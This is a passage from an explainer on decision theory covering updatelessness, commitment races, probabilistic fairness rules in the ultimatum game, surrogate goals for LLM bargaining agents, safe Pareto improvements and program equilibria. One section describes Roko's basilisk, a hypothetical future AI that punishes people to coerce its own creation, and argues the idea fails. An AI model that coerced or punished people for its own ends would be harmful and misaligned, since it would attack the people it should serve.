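An updateless agent chooses her policy from her prior, so how much she knew when she formed that prior matters a great deal in a commitment race. A prior formed too early may leave out possibilities that would have changed her mind, while one formed too late already includes her rival's commitments, and she gives in to them. Kokotajlo says that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to this.

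In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai says of his own approach that he is "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". One of his reasons is that commitment races extend to what agents learn by pure reasoning. A logically updateless agent would ignore some of her mathematical conclusions as well as her observations, but he doesn't think it is clear how to make this work.

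He also describes many UDT agents and a few CDT agents who meet in random pairs to play a one-off prisoner's dilemma, without knowing which theory the other player follows. The UDT agents cooperate because most of the people they meet reason as they do. With the payoffs used earlier for the twins, defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so the CDT agents end up at least $1,000 richer on average. They have no reason to become UDT agents, so Dai asks what basis we have for calling UDT a clear advance. One commenter replied that you can always profit when others wrongly believe you will choose as they do. Another thought that later mathematical work supported UDT's main intuition, but Dai still considered most of the problems wide open.

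Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose a way for an updateless agent to revise a commitment that she made in ignorance. In their version of chicken, Alice sees what the other driver does before she chooses. She gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. A normal driver predicts her perfectly and swerves if she would always dare. A crazy driver always dares. Let c be the chance that the driver is crazy. Her two main policies are then worth:

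- Always dare: (1 − c) × 0 + c × (−10) = −10c
- Swerve if the other driver dares: −1

Always daring is better only if c is below 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy drivers, so she plans to dare. She then sees the other driver dare, and it occurs to her that the driver might be crazy. If she is "closed-minded", she ignores this possibility and keeps to her plan. If she is "open-minded", she asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start, and follows the policy that looks best from that revised prior. She then swerves if she settles on 1/2 and dares if she settles on 1/20.

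She only repairs the prior to include a possibility she had overlooked. This differs from ordinary updating, in which she would treat the other driver's dare as evidence that the driver is crazy.

An open-minded Alice can be exploited. If a normal driver foresees that daring will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, that driver will dare for this reason, and she gets −1 instead of 0. A closed-minded Alice can't be manipulated like this, but she crashes into every crazy driver. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior. They prefer the open-minded rule, though it is sometimes exploitable. Whether Alice gives in to a reckless driver then still depends on what her prior should have been. They assume that she has some way of deciding this, but leave open what it is.

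### Accepting $4, most of the time

Yudkowsky suggests a way for agents who disagree about fairness to limit the damage. Suppose Fiona is the responder in the ultimatum game and thinks $5 each is fair. If she rejects every offer below $5, she and a proposer who thinks $4.99 is fair will both get nothing. If she accepts every offer, a proposer who knows this will offer her very little.

Fiona can instead accept low offers only some of the time. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, she accepts with a probability just below 5/6, so the proposer averages slightly less than the $5 from an even split. At 83%, for example, the proposer gets 0.83 × $6 = $4.98 on average and Fiona gets $3.32. A proposer who understands her policy gains nothing by asking for $6.

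The same calculation gives a limit for other offers. The table compares these limits with acceptance rates from one of the experiments that *Ultimatum Game* cites.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Fiona accepts at most | People accepted | Proposer's average against these people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | $6 | 83.3% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | $7 | 71.4% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | 27% | $2.16 |
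| $1 | $9 | 55.6% | 20% | $1.80 |

People were much harsher than the rule requires, which may be sensible if some responders are soft. Suppose Fiona accepts a $3 offer 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. If soft responders accept it 90% of the time, the proposer gets an average of $6.30 from them. When more than 1 in 14 responders are soft and the rest act like Fiona, the proposer earns more by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5.

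The rule also works against stubborn responders. A proposer facing a robot that someone designed to reject anything below $9 should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. The robot then makes at most $4.95 on average, so nobody gains by building one. But if the proposer knows that the robot is a natural feature of the world, like a field that yields little grain, she should give it the $9. A proposer who follows the rule therefore still has to tell a natural obstacle from a manufactured one.

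In the earlier post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky states the general principle that one should accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than in a fair one. Suppose each side gets 12 from a fair bargain and 8 without a bargain. Fiona should refuse a bargain that gives her 9 and the other side 14, because accepting would reward the other side for demanding more. She can accept one that gives her 10 and the other side 11, because the other side would have got 12 from the fair one.

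Stuart Armstrong responded with a less wasteful scheme, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. If the proposer thinks a 6–4 split is fair and Fiona thinks 5–5 is, the proposer gets $5, Fiona gets $4, and they throw away $1, compared with an average of $1.70 under Yudkowsky's rule. But the amount Fiona allows the proposer doesn't affect what she gets. A commenter objects that a slightly spiteful agent could therefore cut the other's share without losing any money itself.

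The same commenter says punishing unfair offers looks like "pure blackmail". Fiona does declare that she will sometimes destroy money she would rather have, to change the proposer's behaviour. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a later account of the rule, replies that the rule isn't retaliation. She rejects just often enough to make an unfair offer unprofitable, and the proposer can always get $5 by offering $5. This is a good reply if $5 is fair. A proposer who honestly thinks $6 is fair will still see her rejections as a threat.

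The rule leaves open what counts as fair. Yudkowsky asks his readers to suppose that they have a "magical" definition of fairness, and *Cooperative Oracles*, which makes the idea mathematically precise, likewise gives each player a set of outcomes that the player regards as fair. The rule also assumes that the proposer knows how Fiona will respond. If he doesn't, her rejection costs them both money without having influenced his offer.

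### Making the crash less costly

Another approach reduces the harm from the disagreement without resolving it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the basic idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in 2017. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed a more general theory.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an example similar to this one. A shopkeeper lets an AI agent negotiate for him. A rival may threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the shop unless he leaves the local market. So the shopkeeper gives his agent an extra goal, to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is just as likely to give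 in, so the rival loses nothing by switching. But if the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the shopkeeper is unharmed.

This works only if the rival believes that the agent has the new goal. Both threats are equally effective, so the rival also needs a reason to switch to the new one. The shopkeeper might provide one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. The agent also shouldn't start preventing people from burning money when nobody is making threats.

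Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios. Instructing the model worked much worse than the two best methods. One of these trained the model further on examples. The other split the task into three separate steps: detecting a surrogate threat, translating it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and responding to the translation. This three-step method had the fewest side effects. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, so they show that the behaviour is achievable but are weak evidence of how newer models would behave.

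Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves each at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct one for the game of chicken above. They add an option for Felix, "concede", which gives Fiona 8 and Felix 0 whatever she does. He would always rather swerve, so the new option doesn't change how they play. But conceding gives them a total of 8 to share, more than any other outcome.

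Before playing, both sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the two papers will determine what happens:

- If only Fiona writes "dare", Felix concedes and Fiona pays him 3. She gets 5 and he gets 3.
- If only Felix writes "dare", he concedes and she pays him 5. She gets 3 and he gets 5.
- If both write "swerve", he concedes and she pays him 4, so each gets 4.
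- If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Each gets −2 on average.

| | Felix writes "dare" | Felix writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Fiona writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both drivers rank the outcomes exactly as before. In both games, each driver dares one time in six in the equilibrium where each is indifferent between daring and swerving, but their average payoff rises from about 2.67 to 3.83. They don't have to agree on who should swerve or what would be fair, because the new version of every outcome is at least as good for both.

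The argument assumes that the players can bind themselves before playing, that they never choose options such as "concede" on their own, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Even under these assumptions, they may crash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives fast methods for detecting safe Pareto improvements in some settings, but shows that detecting them is computationally hard in others. In the 2026 paper, allowing payments between the players makes such improvements substantially more common and larger in randomly generated games.

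*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies agents who bargain through computer programs. When their demands would otherwise clash, the programs propose better outcomes and adopt one if their proposals match. In a 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni says more work is needed on when each agent would want to take part. Agents who expect a clash to be less harmful may demand more, much as people with insurance may take more risks, and their opponents might then refuse to join. Surrogate goals may also work only if agents adopt them before making any other commitments, in which case agents still have to worry about who commits to what, and when.

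### Roko's basilisk

The best-known alleged acausal threat comes from a July 2010 LessWrong post by a user called Roko. He suggested that a powerful future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't done all they could to help create it. The AI would do this so that people in the past, foreseeing the punishment, would help create it sooner. In popular versions, the AI tortures simulated copies of the people it is punishing. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who sees it, because the idea supposedly endangers only people who have heard of it.

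Causal theorists reject this argument at an early step, because by the time the AI exists, people have either helped or not, and punishing them can't change that. For a CDT agent, punishment would have only a downside. The argument works only if the AI follows something like FDT and treats people's earlier expectations as depending on its present decision.

Even then, the AI's decision would have to affect those expectations. Someone who reads a forum post can't predict the decision function of a machine that nobody has built. The post might frighten her, but her fear would be the same whether or not the AI later punished anyone, so the AI would gain nothing by punishing people. And if she would refuse to help no matter how well she could predict the AI, threatening her would be pointless. Her policy of refusing protects her only from an AI that takes it into account, but an AI that didn't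 would have no reason to make an acausal threat.

People often report that Yudkowsky, who created TDT, believed in Roko's basilisk, mainly because he angrily deleted Roko's post and banned discussion of it on the site for years. In a 2014 Reddit comment, he said he had never thought Roko's argument was correct. He said he deleted the post because it seemed close to ideas that might be harmful and couldn't benefit anyone, and he thought it was wrong to spread such ideas. His principle for dealing with unfair bargains also explicitly rules out giving in to blackmail.

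## Can one get the same results without the disputed assumptions?

Several other theories recommend some of the same acts as FDT, such as taking one box, cooperating with a twin or refusing a blackmailer, without requiring the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output. Some of these theories still judge a choice by more than its effects. If one of them is sound, the objections to FDT's counterpossibles don't refute acausal reasoning in general. Others reach the same verdicts through causal reasoning alone, which would make acausal reasoning unnecessary for those verdicts.

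### Treating the choice as evidence

Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) defends EDT. Eve, who follows EDT, needs only an ordinary conditional probability to cooperate with her twin. She doesn't have to decide whether the two of them compute the same function, so foreign calculators and friends who rely on hunches don't pose a problem for her. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, she could in principle estimate the probability by recording what similar agents chose and how they fared.

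EDT also does well in some cases that involve no predictor and no twin. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a bet that Ahmed devised. The agent is certain that determinism is true. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that she will keep her arm down. Raising her arm and keeping it down each count as accepting a bet on P:

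| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Keep arm down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Carl, who follows CDT, raises his arm because doing so pays $9 more in each column and nobody can affect the past or the laws. But P is false whenever he raises it, so he is certain to lose $1. Eve keeps her arm down and is certain to win $1. There is no mind reader in this case, so Carl can't complain that one has rewarded irrational people. A causal theorist who thinks that a different act would have meant a different past avoids this loss, but Kment constructs a similar bet about the laws of nature that she loses. Fiona, the FDT agent, probably keeps her arm down too, since P is partly a claim about what her decision function returns. But FDT's formula doesn't determine whether her graph includes an arrow from that function to P, so whoever draws the graph has to add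 it.

EDT also does badly in some cases. Eve takes both boxes when they are transparent, pays in XOR blackmail and, in the standard version of the smoking lesion, gives up smoking. She can also choose wrongly between $1 and $100. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray case, a ray has a tiny chance of making her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if it does, she needs a $1,000 check-up.

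Suppose Eve is sure that her reasoning will lead her to take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that a ray had hit her, so she values it at $100 − $1,000 = −$900. She values the $1 at $1, so she takes it. If she were instead sure that her reasoning would lead her to take the $100, she would value the $100 at $100 and the $1 at −$999, and would take the $100. Either belief would be self-fulfilling. Carl and Fiona take the $100 whatever they believe about themselves, because taking it doesn't cause a cosmic ray to hit them.

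An evidentialist can answer that Eve goes wrong only if she holds a very strange belief. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, she takes the $1 only if she thinks there is less than about a 9 in a million chance that her reasoning will lead her to the $100. Hardly anyone has reason to be so sure of choosing badly. Eve can also notice how she reasons. If she has compared the notes and concluded that $100 is better, she would expect to take the $100 if no ray had hit her.

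This is a good answer for people who begin with ordinary doubts about what they will do. It is weaker for a program that can prove facts about its own behaviour, since the program might become certain that it will take the $1 and never find out that taking the $100 was harmless. Carl can also object that no belief about oneself, however strange, should make $1 look better than $100.

An updateless version of EDT avoids much of this trouble. Eve would compare rules instead of acts. She would judge each rule by how well she should expect to do, before observing anything, if she learned that she followed it. A ray changes what she does but not which rule she follows, so learning that her rule is "take the $100" is no evidence of a ray. She still can't evaluate a rule if she is certain that she follows a different one, because her formula then divides by zero.

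In XOR blackmail, learning that she follows the rule "refuse" gives Eve no evidence about termites, but it means she will receive fewer letters, so she refuses. She also refuses in mechanical blackmail and leaves the thousand behind when both boxes are transparent. MacDermott and colleagues think this theory is probably good enough to replace FDT. It seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. According to Adelstein, FDT turns into this theory if an agent treats her function's output as evidence. The theory keeps the acausal part of FDT and drops the counterpossibles, but like FDT, it recommends taking the box with the bomb in it.

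### When the past settles the choice

Kment thinks that Ahmed's bets refute CDT and that some versions of Newcomb's problem refute EDT. He proposes a mixture of the two theories that starts from the facts the agent's decision doesn't causally affect, which include the laws of nature and normally the whole past. He says that if an agent knows a fact is of this kind, she should never evaluate an option by imagining that the fact is false. Carl does this when he imagines raising his arm and winning $10, because he knows that the past and the laws rule that out.

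Kment therefore has the agent evaluate each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts leave room for it. What follows depends on whether she thinks those facts determine her act:

- If she is certain that they do, then supposing that they leave room for one-boxing amounts to supposing that she one-boxes. She ends up with EDT's values.
- If she is certain that they don't, the assumption adds nothing to what she already believes. She ends up with CDT's values.
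- If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the two.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that the agent initially thinks box B is as likely to be full as empty. The values are then:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected facts determine her act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Unaffected facts leave both acts open | $500,000 | $501,000 |

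One-boxing is $979,000 better in the first row and only $1,000 worse in the second, so it is the better choice if the first row gets more than 1/980 of the weight. If the agent also thinks beforehand that she is equally likely to take either option, she gives the first row that much weight once she thinks there is about a 0.2% chance that the unaffected facts determine her act. So on Kment's theory, almost anyone who isn't completely convinced of indeterminism should take one box in this version of the problem.

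Kment has to give up the usual dominance argument. He allows dominance reasoning only when the probability of each state stays the same whichever option the agent supposes to be possible. He can then derive one-boxing from causal facts and ordinary probabilities, without needing to know whether the predictor runs the agent's function. On his account, a deterministic program that faces an exact copy of itself should also cooperate.

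But if an agent is certain that the past determines her act, she seems to make EDT's mistakes as well. She should then pay in XOR blackmail and give up smoking in the standard version of the lesion problem. She takes both transparent boxes whatever she thinks about determinism, because her decision doesn't affect the money she can see.

Kment's advice can also change abruptly. Suppose the agent is certain that the past and the laws make one of her options 99.99% likely without guaranteeing it. Both options are still possible, so two-boxing is $1,000 better. If she becomes certain that they guarantee it, one-boxing is $979,000 better. MacAskill finds this kind of leap implausible in FDT. Kment replies that the probabilities she should use, which assume each option is possible, also change abruptly, so it is unsurprising that the values do too. That explains the leap, but someone who finds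 the leap absurd can take its absurdity as a reason not to use those probabilities.

James Joyce defends CDT's answer to a bet like Ahmed's by arguing that an agent has no real choice if the past and the laws determine her act, and that she should deliberate as if they don't. Kment answers that the past might determine her act by determining that she makes a genuine decision to perform it. He also imagines an agent who is nearly certain of determinism and must bet for or against it. Betting for it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the case where determinism is true and bet against it to win $1, which seems like bad advice.

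### Making the decision a cause of the prediction

In 2012 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal theorists should take one box. He thinks their usual models omit something the agent knows about herself, which is that her beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts. He adds this state of mind to the causal graph. In Newcomb's problem, it causes both her act and the prediction, since the predictor forecasts her act by working out what state she will decide from. If she evaluates states of mind instead of physical acts, the state that leads to one-boxing also leads to the million. Spohn treats Kavka's toxin puzzle in the same way.

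Spohn's graph resembles the one Yudkowsky draws for Andy, the simulated mind, with a state of mind in place of an abstract computation. MacDermott and colleagues note some similarity between Spohn's theory and updateful FDT. But everything in Spohn's graph is an ordinary cause, so the agent never has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She can presumably also keep smoking, because the lesion affects her state of mind, not the other way around.

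The proposal is most convincing when the predictor has observed the state from which the agent decides. Suppose instead the predictor studied her last week and she first heard of the boxes today. The intention she forms today can't have caused last week's prediction. At most, her character last week caused both. A two-boxer will say this puts her back in the original problem, with her character playing the role of the lesion. Spohn's graph also doesn't seem to justify cooperating with a twin who grew up on the other side of the universe, since no arrow runs from one twin's mind to the other's.

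### Sticking to the best plan

Other philosophers have tried to show that it can be rational to carry out a good plan even when one would gain by abandoning it. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two kinds of people in the prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximiser defects whenever defecting gives her a better outcome. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, provided she gains from mutual cooperation, and defects against everyone else.

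Gauthier assumed that people can partly see each other's dispositions. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator is worth 3, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1 and being exploited 0. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. If half the population is of each kind, their average payoffs are:

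- Constrained: ½ × (1 + p) + ½ × (1 − q) = 1 + ½ × (p − q)
- Straightforward: ½ × (1 + 2q) + ½ × 1 = 1 + q

Constrained maximisers do better if p is more than three times q. Ordinary causes explain the cooperation, because other people can see what a constrained maximiser is like and cooperate with her as a result. But this result only shows that the disposition is worth having. Gauthier needs his further claim, that acting on such a disposition is rational, to conclude that she should cooperate when she would do better by defecting.

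Edward McClennen (1990) defended a similar idea, which he called resolute choice. He contrasted it with sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what she will want later and rejects any plan she would abandon. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a sophisticated chooser does as badly as Eve and Carl. A resolute chooser plans to promise and pay, and later pays because that was her plan.

A resolute chooser must already have a plan. If a blackmailer's letter takes her by surprise, she has no earlier resolution to keep and may as well pay. Christopher Meacham (2010) discussed a rule that removes this limitation. The agent does whatever she would have bound herself to do, judging by her initial beliefs, even if she never had a chance to bind herself. This is very close to updatelessness, and Yudkowsky and Soares list Meacham, Spohn and Gauthier among those who explored similar ideas.

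If the agent uses CDT to judge what she would have bound herself to do, Meacham's rule leads her to take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and to refuse in both blackmail problems. She also smokes, since binding herself not to would not improve her health. She never has to suppose anything mathematically impossible. But she defects against the distant twin, because binding herself to cooperate would not have bound the twin.

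Any rule about plans needs care when the agent can see the prediction. Suppose the agent plans to take one box if she sees that box B is empty and both if she sees that it is full. If the predictor fills box B whenever he expects one-boxing, every prediction he makes will be wrong, even though he is supposed to be highly accurate. According to MacDermott and colleagues, Meacham avoids this contradiction by forbidding such plans. They prefer a predictor who forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, in which case no plan can produce a contradiction.

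### Good dispositions that lead to wrong acts

MacAskill's view that a good disposition can produce an irrational act is part of a wider proposal in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He keeps CDT but uses it to judge acts, characters, rules and decision procedures separately, each by its own expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is then the right act, at least if the other player would spend the money badly. But the right character may be a cooperative one, because other people can often tell what someone is like, and cooperating may bring more opportunities to cooperate. MacAskill thinks similar points apply to blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

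On this view, FDT isn't really a rival to CDT. CDT is a standard for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recommend a procedure for agents to follow. MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. Nobody could do the calculations CDT, EDT or FDT require from moment to moment, and he is glad to follow rough rules of thumb instead.

His proposal avoids all of FDT's disputed assumptions, but at the moment of choice it implies both that it is right to be a one-boxer and that it is right to take both boxes. An agent deciding how to act has to follow the second verdict, although she would have been better off as a person who ignored it. The proposal also helps only if her disposition can still cause something. If she first thinks about predictors after one has studied her and left, becoming a one-boxer gains her nothing. The AI system in retro blackmail is in this position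 throughout its existence.

One could also read FDT itself as advice about commitments. It would then describe what a causal theorist commits to if she resolves today to act as she would have precommitted to act, even in situations she hasn't foreseen. This reading wouldn't imply that every act the resolution requires is rational. If she sees MacAskill's bomb in the left-hand box, she takes that box because of her resolution, but she can agree with MacAskill that taking it is irrational.

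This makes FDT's advice easier to accept, since its defender no longer has to call the act rational or claim that the past depends on it. People do sometimes get up early just because they resolved to the night before. Whether anyone could keep such a resolution while looking at a bomb is a question for psychologists, and if the agent would waver, a good predictor will foresee it. As in retro blackmail, the resolution also comes too late to affect predictions based on what the agent was like before she made it. She still has to work out what a commitment would have achieved against someone who reasons much, but not exactly, as she does, and for that she needs one of the theories of dependence she hoped to avoid.

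### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists can get cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma without a new theory of choice. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before it acts. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

Suppose Carl's opponent hands in this program and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier twins case. If Carl hands in the same program, both programs cooperate and he gets $1,000,000. If he hands in any other program, his opponent's program defects and he gets at most $1,000, so he hands in the same one. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium because neither player gains by switching programs. He showed that players can reach a wide range of outcomes this way, as long as each gets at least as much as they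 could guarantee for themselves.

The rule is fragile because a single extra space in one program makes both defect. FairBot avoids this problem by looking for a proof that the other program will cooperate instead of checking for identical code, so two differently written versions can still cooperate.

These results show that selfish players who follow CDT can cooperate in a one-off dilemma if they choose programs that others can read. Carl's choice of program causes his opponent's program to cooperate, so he isn't reasoning acausally. The results don't show that someone who has to choose between the two acts directly should cooperate. Tennenholtz's program doesn't compare options, and Carl has already made his choice when it starts running. The results also don't show that rational players will end up cooperating, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. They don't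 apply to twins who are too far apart to read each other's code.

### Comparing the verdicts

The table below assumes perfect predictors in both blackmail problems and uses the standard smoking lesion. "Updateless CDT" covers Meacham's rule when the agent uses CDT to judge what she would have bound herself to do. Spohn's theory is closest to updateful FDT. MacAskill's verdicts on acts match CDT's. Kment's agent follows EDT's row if she is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and CDT's row if she is certain that they don't.

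Updateless CDT agrees with FDT about all five problems, so someone who only wants these verdicts doesn't need acausal reasoning. They disagree about retro blackmail and twins. Someone who thinks she should cooperate with a causally unconnected twin can't rely on updateless CDT, but she can still avoid counterpossibles by following either version of EDT. She then has to accept EDT's verdict on the smoking lesion or explain it away.

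| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, box B full | Smoking lesion | XOR blackmail | Mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke | Refuse | Pay |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Abstain | Pay | Pay |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Smoke | Refuse | Pay |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Smoke | Refuse | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Abstain | Refuse | Refuse |
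| FDT | One box | One box | Smoke | Refuse | Refuse |
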